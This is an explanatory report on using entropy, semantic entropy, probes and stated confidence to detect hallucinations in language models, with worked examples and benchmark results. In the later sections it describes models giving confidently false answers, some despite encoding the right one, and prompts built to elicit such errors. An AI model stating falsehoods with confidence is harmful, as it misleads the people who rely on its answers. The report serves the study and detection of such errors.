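# Entropy as a sign of hallucination, incoherent reasoning or useful exploration in language models

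## What do entropy, hallucination and incoherence mean for a language model?

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for everything that could come next. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread. It is zero when one continuation has all the probability and large when many continuations have a similar share. Claude Shannon introduced the measure in 1948 for the theory of communication. Researchers looking for made-up answers from language models now treat high entropy as a warning, while those training a model to solve hard problems may try to keep entropy from falling, because a model with zero entropy tries the same solution every time.

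### How a model produces text

The unit of text is the token, a word or part of one, often three or four characters long. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The Bank of Canada is expected to". A model might assign a probability of 0.6 to "raise" as the next token, 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold". In sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

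Temperature (T) changes the probabilities before the software draws a token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the Bank of Canada probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Near zero, the software almost always draws the most probable token. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. For example, "top-p 0.95" keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

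The variety in a set of sampled answers depends on both the model and the sampling settings. Pesaranghader and Li caution that loose settings can inflate entropy, while tight ones can hide real inconsistency. Developers have no agreed standard for these settings. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) used the developers' recommended settings for three open models, with temperature 1.0 and no cut-off for one, and temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for the other two. Entropies measured under such different settings are not directly comparable.

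A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text, before its final answer. The probability of an answer then depends on the trace:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(trace | question) × p(answer | question, trace),

where the sum runs over all possible traces. Suppose half of a model's traces work their way to 12 and half to 15. By the end of any one trace the answer is practically settled, and the last token has almost no entropy. Across repeated attempts the answer is a coin toss. Whoever measures only at the end of a single attempt will miss this.

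### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, −log p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An outcome with probability 0.97 has a surprisal of 0.03 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.61. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σ p log p.

If four options have probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the likely option contributes 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 0.03 to the entropy H and each unlikely one contributes 0.01 × 4.61 ≈ 0.05, so H is about 0.17. If all four are equally likely, each has a surprisal of 1.39, so H is also 1.39, the highest value possible for four options. e^H is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy, which is about 1.2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

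Entropy describes the whole distribution before a token is drawn, while surprisal describes how unlikely the drawn token was. In the lopsided case, the entropy is only 0.17, but three draws in a hundred produce a token with a surprisal of 4.61. The two are easy to confuse because researchers average both over a response and use both as token-level uncertainty scores. *LProp* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents, lists them as separate baselines.

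The formula uses only probabilities. A model that puts 0.97 on "Paris" as the capital of France has an entropy of 0.17, and so does one that puts 0.97 on "Lyon". Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that entropy is a property of the model's own distribution, while correctness depends on an outside set of valid answers, and there is no reason in advance to expect the two to be correlated.

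### Four kinds of entropy

"The entropy of a model" is ambiguous until we specify which options the probability is spread over. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with one of four strings, each with probability 1/4. The strings could be "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", or they could be "Paris", "Rome", "Madrid" and "London".

| Quantity | Options it is spread over | Four wordings of "Paris" | Four different cities |
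|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, first position | possible next tokens | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Predictive entropy | whole output strings | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Answer entropy | final answers | 0 if one extracts the city, 1.39 if one compares raw strings | 1.39 |
| Semantic entropy | groups of outputs with the same meaning | 0 | 1.39 |

Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities at one position. In both cases the four strings begin with different tokens, so the token entropy at the first position is 1.39. The first token determines the rest, so the token entropy at every later position is zero. Many papers use the same name for an average over a response or a reasoning step, which can hide a single high-entropy position among many where the grammar allows only one token.

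Predictive entropy is the entropy over whole outputs. It equals the sum of the token entropies along each output, averaged over possible outputs. In this example, that is 1.39 plus a string of zeros. Nobody can list every possible output, so researchers sample some and average their negative log-probabilities. Longer outputs tend to score higher because they have more tokens, so researchers often divide by length. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, noted that this step has little theoretical justification. It amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false.

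A reasoning model's output can include thousands of tokens of trace, most of which do not matter to the person who asked. Answer entropy leaves out the trace and measures how spread out the final answers are. To estimate it, one samples many responses and counts how often each final answer appears. If seven of ten responses end in 12 and three in 15, the estimate is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3) ≈ 0.61. Self-consistency, a standard way to improve accuracy, uses the same counts to pick the most common answer, here 12. Counting works well for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but with free text it runs into the problem in the table's third row. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), a study of how models respond when part of a text is missing, compares answers as strings and lists as a limitation that paraphrases count as different answers, which can overstate the spread.

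Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy to solve this. Their method groups sampled outputs that share a meaning, adds up the probabilities in each group, and computes the entropy over the groups. Two outputs share a meaning if each implies the other. In their example, a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94. Merging the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) points out that without such merging, a model can be entirely certain of a fact and still look highly uncertain.

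### Hallucination and confabulation

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported. When a task supplies a source, such as a document to summarise, any detail the model adds that is not supported by the source is a hallucination, even if it is true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that whenever researchers use the word, they assume some reference world, such as a knowledge base or a source document, and that they should state which one they mean.

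Researchers don't agree on what "hallucination" means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They want to restrict the word to wrong answers stated without expressing doubt. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

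"Confabulation" is even more ambiguous, with at least three meanings. NIST, the US standards institute, used it in 2024 as the general term for false content that an AI system presents confidently, including statements that contradict its earlier ones. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it more narrowly for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes the answer. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. This definition excludes cases where a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

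Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense. They call an error a confabulation only if no rephrasing, change of instruction or change of sampling settings recovers the right answer, and otherwise they call it a "semantic illusion". So if a model answers a question about sotorasib wrongly but gets it right on another try, the wrong answer does not count as a confabulation.

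From here on, this report uses the word in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, because that sense covers the errors that entropy might detect. Answers that vary arbitrarily between samples produce answer entropy almost by definition, while a misconception that the model repeats on every attempt produces none. How well entropy detects "hallucinations" in a test therefore depends on how many of the errors vary between samples.

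### Two senses of incoherence

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), calls a step in a reasoning trace incoherent if the earlier steps don't supply what it needs. For example, "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if the trace never explained where 42 came from. The survey distinguishes coherence from validity, which is about logical correctness. If you delete a step from a sound proof, the next step becomes incoherent but remains valid, because you can still deduce it from what came before. Coherence is also partly subjective, and annotators of different datasets have disagreed about whether the same trivial-looking step was necessary.

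A model's behaviour over many attempts is incoherent when the outcomes differ. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way and measures error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent mistake.

Neither sense of incoherence implies the other. A model can repeat the same incoherent trace every time and always reach the same answer, or it can produce four coherent traces that reach four different answers. Answer entropy measures only variation in the final answers. It doesn't require an answer key, but error-incoherence does, because splitting error into parts requires knowing what counts as an error.

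### Calibration and AUROC

To test whether entropy warns of errors, researchers need a way to grade a warning score. They ask two separate things of it.

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. Of a hundred answers it gives with 80% confidence, about eighty should be correct. The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, we group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

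AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures how well entropy ranks wrong answers above right ones. It is the probability that a random wrong answer has higher entropy than a random right one. If three right answers have entropies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 1.2, there are six pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer at 1.2 has the higher entropy in all three of its pairs, and the one at 0.5 does in two of its three, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score unrelated to correctness would get 0.5, and a perfect ranking would get 1.

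A confidence score can rank right answers above wrong ones and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right, with 99% confidence in each right answer and 90% in each wrong one. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But none of the answers given 90% confidence is correct, and the expected calibration error is about 0.46. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) notes that the reverse also happens. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors.

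Calibration applies to entropy only after someone uses questions with known answers to convert it into a probability of being right. This is one reason studies of entropy mostly report AUROC. Del and colleagues chose AUROC because the confidence scores they studied may rank answers correctly even when the scores themselves are off. But even with a good AUROC, a user does not know at what entropy to stop trusting an answer.

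### Four causes of high entropy

Entropy is interesting as a warning because it can reflect missing knowledge. If neither the training data nor the prompt settles a question, the model spreads probability over the candidate answers. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* tested this by removing part of the passage that a question was about. Answer entropy rose as information was removed, though less consistently where a model had memorised the answer.

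A question can also have several acceptable answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested small open models on open-ended survey questions, 200 times each. When asked for the most important problem, a question with no wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an answer entropy of 4.81 nats, equivalent to about 120 equally likely answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 1.26 nats on the same question, and 2.92 when the wording varied between calls. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people with AI models on puzzles that have more than one valid solution. People spread their choices more evenly than the models in every family of puzzles, and came close to the maximum for sudoku. The comparison counted only correct solutions, so the difference in entropy does not reflect errors.

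The four ways to say "Paris" are an example of free choice of wording. An undecided choice between methods looks similar at the token level. To find 15% of 80, a model can multiply 80 by 0.15, or take 10% and add half as much again. If both openings are equally likely, the token entropy where they diverge is 0.69, and both methods give 12. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025), which uses entropy to study reasoning traces, warns against interpreting the size of entropy in isolation. High entropy may be productive exploration or confusion, and low entropy may be justified confidence or premature commitment to a wrong path.

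Choosing the right kind of entropy excludes some of these causes. Grouping outputs by meaning removes variation in wording, and comparing only final answers removes variation in method, provided the methods lead to the same answer. Where entropy occurs in the output can also help identify its cause. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026), which studies models that turn plain requests into network configurations, measures entropy separately for command keywords and for the values filled into them. In the paper's interpretation, high entropy over the values suggests that the request left something unspecified, while high entropy over the keywords suggests uncertainty about the task or the syntax.

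Missing knowledge and several acceptable answers are harder to tell apart, because both raise all four entropies. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four cities has an entropy of 1.39 whether the question was "What is the capital of France?" or "Name a European capital". Statisticians call uncertainty from missing information epistemic, and uncertainty that lies in the thing being predicted aleatoric. Farquhar and colleagues say their analysis does not distinguish the two, and Kuhn and colleagues say epistemic uncertainty is hard to estimate for very large models because it takes special methods that need a lot of computation.

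## How well does high entropy detect made-up facts?

Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording, so of the four entropies it comes closest to measuring whether a model is uncertain about a fact. In the experiments that made it well known, it was higher for wrong answers than for right ones about 79% of the time. In newer comparisons, which cover newer models and more kinds of task, that figure is lower, and scores that take less computation often do better.

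### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn and colleagues published the algorithm in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it in 2024. Suppose we ask a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets and want to know whether to trust the reply.

The first step is to sample K responses to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used K = 10 at temperature 1, excluded the least likely tokens, and changed only the random seed. Here are ten invented responses, with the groups that the next steps will put them in:

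| Sample | Response | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | KRAS G12C | A (new) |
| 2 | It targets the KRAS G12C mutation | A |
| 3 | KRAS G12D | B (new) |
| 4 | Sotorasib inhibits KRAS G12C | A |
| 5 | EGFR | C (new) |
| 6 | The KRAS protein with the G12C mutation | A |
| 7 | The drug targets KRAS G12D | B |
| 8 | Mutant KRAS, specifically G12C | A |
| 9 | The G12C mutant of KRAS | A |
| 10 | KRAS with the G12D mutation | B |

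The next step is to test whether two responses entail each other. A second model reads the question with one response and judges whether the other response follows from it, then repeats the test in the opposite direction. The model needs the question because "KRAS G12C" alone is not a statement and implies nothing. It tests both directions because "a mutant KRAS protein" follows from "KRAS G12C" but not the reverse, so the two responses belong in separate groups. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. When they labelled 300 cases by hand, its judgements were right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other.

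The software then clusters the responses by taking them in order and comparing each one with the first member of every existing group. A response joins the first group it matches, or starts a new group if it matches none. In the example this takes 12 comparisons, while checking every pair would take 45.

The fourth step estimates the probability of each group. The simplest way is to use the share of responses that fall in each group, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the model's token probabilities are available, the software can instead add up the probabilities of the responses in each group and rescale the totals to sum to one. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well.

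The semantic entropy is then

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

Without grouping, the ten different strings would have an entropy of log 10 ≈ 2.30, the same as ten unrelated answers. Kuhn and colleagues' original estimate averaged the groups' surprisals with equal weight, which would give 1.34 here, so values from the two papers are not on the same scale.

An entropy of 0.90 means little without a threshold. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) sets one by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms. The method collects calibration questions that the model answers correctly and checks how unusual the new score would be among them. Suppose there are 99 such questions and three have a semantic entropy of 0.90 or more. The new question gets a p-value of (1 + 3)/(1 + 99)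 = 0.04, so someone who accepts false alarms on 5% of correctly answered questions would flag it. The full procedure also adds a safety margin and combines several scores. It limits false alarms but not missed errors. If the model had answered "KRAS G12D" ten times, the entropy would be zero and no useful threshold would catch the error.

The score is also computed for each question, not each response, so the correct "KRAS G12C" and the incorrect "KRAS G12D" both get 0.90. A high score indicates that the model is likely to confabulate on that question, but not which of its answers is wrong.

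### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models from 2022, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA has trivia questions that the model must answer from memory, and CoQA has questions about a passage that the model can read. With the largest model (30 billion parameters), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the different meanings among the sampled answers worked nearly as well on TriviaQA (0.79) but not on CoQA (0.66). When the model got a trivia question wrong, its ten samples contained 3.9 different meanings on average, compared with 1.9 when it got the question right.

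At a low sampling temperature, the samples were more accurate but too similar to each other. Raising the temperature made them more varied but less accurate. A temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC.

Farquhar and colleagues tried more models and subjects. They combined six models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and elementary maths problems. They withheld the source passages that come with some of the questions, because with the passages the models made too few mistakes to study. Over the 30 combinations, the average AUROCs were:

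- 0.790 for semantic entropy
- 0.698 for showing the model its own alternative answers and asking whether its main answer was true
- 0.691 for predictive entropy, normalised by length
- 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states to predict whether it would be right

The result for semantic entropy was also stable, between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

A paragraph contains many facts, and resampling it mostly changes which facts come up, so Farquhar and colleagues scored each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the six questions. This score detected false claims better than asking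 GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true.

Grouping answers by meaning sometimes goes wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 Chat answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The answers agree, but the method put them in separate groups and flagged a confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which are arbitrary errors, and not errors a model makes consistently. They also say the method does not guarantee factuality. They had no labels showing which errors were arbitrary, so their experiments count every wrong answer. They therefore treat 0.79 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

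They also infer that confabulations were one of the main types of error in these models, because the classifier trained on internal states did worse than semantic entropy even though it could have caught consistent errors as well. This inference depends on how good the classifier was. In newer tests, described below, such classifiers beat semantic entropy on most tasks, so the inference may not hold for newer models.

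### Estimates from a single response

Sampling ten responses takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) propose the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which needs only the token entropies of a single response.

To prepare, they collect token entropies from earlier responses by the same model, ideally ones known to be correct. For any value z, F(z) is the fraction of those tokens with an entropy of z or less. For a new response, they take the mean and the maximum token entropy and compute

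CES = √(F(mean) × F(maximum)).

Suppose a response has five tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 2.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the maximum is 2.1. If F(0.5) = 0.80 and F(2.1) = 0.98, the CES is 0.89. A response with an entropy of 0.5 at every token has the same mean but a lower maximum, so its CES is only 0.80. The CES includes the maximum to catch a single high-entropy token, such as the year in an otherwise routine sentence.

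Villani and colleagues tested CES on eight question-answering datasets with six open models of up to 13 billion parameters and four OpenAI models. Token entropies differed slightly between right and wrong answers. In the median experiment, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 10 percentage points. CES had an average rank of 6.29 among 17 scores, close to the best average of 6.16. It beat semantic entropy in 72% of experiments, but the difference between the two was not significant in the overall statistical comparison.

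The gain over simpler scores is small. Villani and colleagues give full results for two models, which we can average over the eight datasets:

| Score | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| CES | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Adding the maximum and the reference distribution improved AUROC by less than 0.01. All the CES figures come from the same responses that supplied the reference distribution, but this probably didn't inflate them much, because the version shown here used no correctness labels. Villani and colleagues say that CES works poorly on responses under ten tokens, and that no test of this kind can work when a model is confidently wrong.

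A score for a whole response also doesn't show which name or date to check. In *HalluEntity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled 18,785 words and short phrases (entities) in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. About 15% were hallucinated. They then ran 17 other models over the text to get token probabilities. With Llama3-8B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.57, barely above chance. At the threshold that best balanced missed hallucinations against false alarms, it caught 86% of the hallucinated entities, but only 17% of the entities it flagged were hallucinated. In a text with 100 entities, 15 of them false, it would flag about 13 of the false ones and 63 of the true ones.

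Many of these false alarms are names, because a birthplace or a film title has many plausible alternatives even when the one in the text is true. In one biography, a score that combined token probability and entropy flagged both "American" and "A Bronx Tale", which were correct. Uncertainty also depends on a word's position in the sentence. A sentence can begin in many ways, but after "He was born in", even an invented town fits. Yeh and colleagues found hallucinations in 9% of cases among the first six words of a sentence and 36% among the last six, while the models' uncertainty was highest at the start.

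The probabilities came from models that had not written the biographies. Llama's uncertainty about where someone was born reflects gaps in Llama's own knowledge, and ChatGPT's token entropies might have done better. Still, the choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. The best score, Focus, counts only keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and raises a word's score if it depends on earlier words that scored high. It reached an AUROC of 0.78, and 38% of what it flagged was hallucinated.

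More recent detectors verify the facts instead of measuring uncertainty. *Enoki* (2026) describes one that extracts facts from an answer and checks each one. On the same dataset, its AUROC is 0.80, hardly better than Focus. But its average precision, which summarises how many flags are correct across all thresholds, is 0.55, compared with 0.40 for Focus. When only 15% of entities are false, precision reflects a reader's experience better than AUROC does.

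Another way to avoid repeated sampling is to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally at each token. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) record a hidden state for each question in a set and calculate semantic entropy from ten sampled responses. They then train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from the hidden state whether the entropy is high or low. Training requires sampling but no answer key. Once trained, the probe needs only one response, or none if it uses the hidden state at the last token of the question. They found that these probes transferred better to new kinds of question than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, but did not perform as well as full sampling.

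### How entropy methods compare across tasks

Most of this evidence comes from short factual questions, and each team chose its own models, prompts and settings. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors under the same conditions on 17 datasets, including summaries, maths, code and tool use. They tested all of them on four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

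| Detector | What it uses | Questions | Summaries | Maths | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 5 samples, token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Length-normalised predictive entropy | 5 samples, token probabilities | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity (average surprisal) | 1 response, token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
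| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions between samples) | 1 response and 5 samples, text only | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 1 response, hidden states | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| SAPLMA (probe trained on right and wrong answers) | 1 response, hidden states | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

No detector was best everywhere, and the ranking changed from model to model, but semantic entropy did poorly throughout. On question answering, it scored between 0.59 and 0.66 across the four models, and perplexity, which needs no extra samples, beat it on all four. SAPLMA scored between 0.74 and 0.81, but it had the advantage of training on labelled answers from the same datasets.

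This is far below 0.79, perhaps partly because Li, Fang and colleagues used five samples instead of ten. The counting version of semantic entropy can take only seven different values with five samples, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. The number of samples is unlikely to explain the poor results in maths, where Villani and colleagues also found semantic entropy close to chance (0.53 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.54 for GPT-4o-mini on grade-school problems). The entailment test is a plausible cause, because two worked solutions can reach the same number by different steps, and a model comparing the full texts may not classify them as implying each other.

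The good results for semantic entropy probes are harder to explain, because a probe trained to predict semantic entropy can detect errors much better than semantic entropy itself. Entropy estimated from five samples is noisy, and training the probe on many questions may average out the noise. But on question answering with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the probe and semantic entropy both scored 0.66.

### Semantic entropy against stated confidence

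An alternative that takes less compute is to ask the model how sure it is. Podolak and Verma (2025) compared the two approaches in *Read Your Own Mind*, testing DeepSeek R1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 270 questions about facts and mathematics. To measure semantic entropy, they sampled ten short answers without reasoning. To measure stated confidence, they asked the model for an answer and a percentage, either immediately or after a reasoning trace. If the model stopped reasoning too early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

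| AUROC | All questions | Facts | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence after about 220 tokens of reasoning | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers without reasoning | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Without reasoning, the stated confidence percentage was little better than chance, while semantic entropy was reliable for both factual and maths questions. Stated confidence caught up once the reasoning reached about 200 tokens on factual questions and 3,500 on maths. On factual questions, the extra reasoning made the percentages more informative but did not make the answers more accurate.

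Podolak and Verma conclude that the model cannot assess its own uncertainty directly and must first explore alternatives, either in separate samples or within one trace. As evidence, they had a different model, GPT-4o-mini, read a 3,400-token trace and predict which answer DeepSeek would choose. The entropy of that prediction detected DeepSeek's errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence did (0.84 against 0.85).

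Kossen and colleagues' probes suggest a weaker conclusion. In the models they studied, the hidden states carried information about semantic entropy before the model had written any tokens. If the same is true of DeepSeek R1-32B, the uncertainty is present from the start, but the model fails to express it as a percentage. Podolak and Verma tested one model and didn't probe its hidden states.

### What detection costs

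In Podolak and Verma's experiment, generating ten short answers took about 218 tokens per question, compared with 15 for one answer with a stated confidence. That is about fourteen times as many, but no more than a short reasoning trace uses. The computation required grows quickly for long outputs. Farquhar and colleagues' method for biographies needs 18 extra answers per claim, or around 130 for a biography with seven claims, plus the calls that write the questions and compare the answers.

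Using fewer samples saves money but is more likely to miss variation in a model's answers. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and something else 20% of the time. Five samples will all give the main answer 33% of the time, making the measured entropy zero. With ten samples, this happens 11% of the time. Li, Fang and colleagues found that methods based on repeated sampling were consistently the most expensive, and that the extra cost brought less benefit on question answering than on reasoning and code.

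Access to the model also limits which methods people can use. The counting version of semantic entropy needs only text, so it works with any model that people can query repeatedly. CES and perplexity need token probabilities, which some providers do not release. Probes need hidden states, so in practice they can be used only on open models or by the companies that run closed ones.

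## When is a false answer given with low entropy, and a good one with high entropy?

Entropy is low when a model gives the same false answer in almost every sample, so a detector based on entropy misses the error. Entropy can be high when a question has several acceptable answers, in which case the detector flags a good answer as false. Both mistakes happen even when entropy is calculated correctly, because it measures how widely the answers are spread, and in these cases the spread has little to do with error.

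### Why a firm falsehood looks like a firm truth

If one model puts 0.97 on "Paris" as the capital of France and another puts 0.97 on "Lyon", replacing entropy with another formula does not help to tell them apart. The largest probability, the gap between the top two answers and the number of different answers can all be the same for both models, and any formula gives the same result for the same probabilities. To separate the two cases, a detector needs other information, such as the model's hidden states, a second model or a source to check against.

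Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Illusion of Certainty* that when a question has exactly one right answer, high entropy means the right answer can't have a high probability, because no answer does. Low entropy doesn't show whether the right answer's probability is high or low. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.97, the right answer has a surprisal of 0.03 nats if it is that one, and at least 3.5 nats if it is any other. The second case must be rare if the model's average surprisal on right answers is low, but this only limits the number of confident errors and doesn't help identify them.

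Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most uncertainty scores are a kind of unsupervised clustering. Semantic entropy explicitly groups responses, and a tight group can be wrong. They extend the argument to asking the model whether its own answer is true, which they say only tests whether the answer lies in a high-confidence region of the model's hidden states. Their evidence for this is thin: a plot of hidden states from one model on one dataset. Their figures also suggest that the two methods measure rather different things. The lists of the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain had only about 15% of their questions in common, compared with 10% for random lists. So the methods may still be worth combining, even though they share a weakness.

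### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

One source of firm falsehoods is training data that contains them. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, wanted to exclude these cases and look only at errors on questions where the model has the right answer available. Their test has three steps:

1. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly every time, both when it always takes the most probable token and when it samples.
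2. They ask the same questions inside a longer prompt. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob take a hard test that they only need to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
3. They collect the questions that the model now gets wrong and measure how certain it was.

One study measured certainty using the probability of the first answer token, the difference between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a balanced sample. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were classed as certain.

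Models tuned to follow instructions assigned higher probabilities to their hallucinations. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the hallucinations from the base version of Mistral-7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9. High-probability errors also recurred across prompts more often than expected by chance. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the sets of these errors under the two prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size.

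Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorted hallucinations into four types:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model can produce the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model cannot | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The researchers checked their test for knowledge with steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it generates text. They reasoned that steering can bring out a right answer only if the model already encodes it. Steering reduced hallucinations by up to 22% where the test had found knowledge, and by less than 8% where it had not. Between 9% and 43% of the hallucinations that occurred despite knowledge came with high certainty.

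These percentages don't estimate how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because the prompts were chosen to produce them. Some of the "hallucinations" from the Alice and Bob prompt could also be good predictions of what Bob would say, since a language model continues text, and a story about a student who only needs to pass may naturally continue with a wrong answer. The child's prompt gives the model less reason to answer wrongly, but it also produced errors made with high certainty.

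### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define self-consistent errors without considering what the model knows. They take the model's most probable answer and 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. An error is self-consistent if all 16 answers are wrong and mean the same thing, and inconsistent if any sample differs in meaning.

They then built two test sets for each model with the same right answers and equal numbers of errors, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only inconsistent ones. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

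| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the response | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Correctness probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Correctness probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent ones. A score below 0.5 means it ranked right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, which were selected because the samples agreed. Their entropy is therefore close to zero, while some of the right answers vary a little between samples.

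The probe results are more informative, because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't guarantee that a probe will fail on them. Correctness probes, which learn from labelled hidden states, still did worse on these errors for every model and dataset. In these models, the hidden states for true answers apparently differ less from those for consistent false answers than from those for inconsistent false answers.

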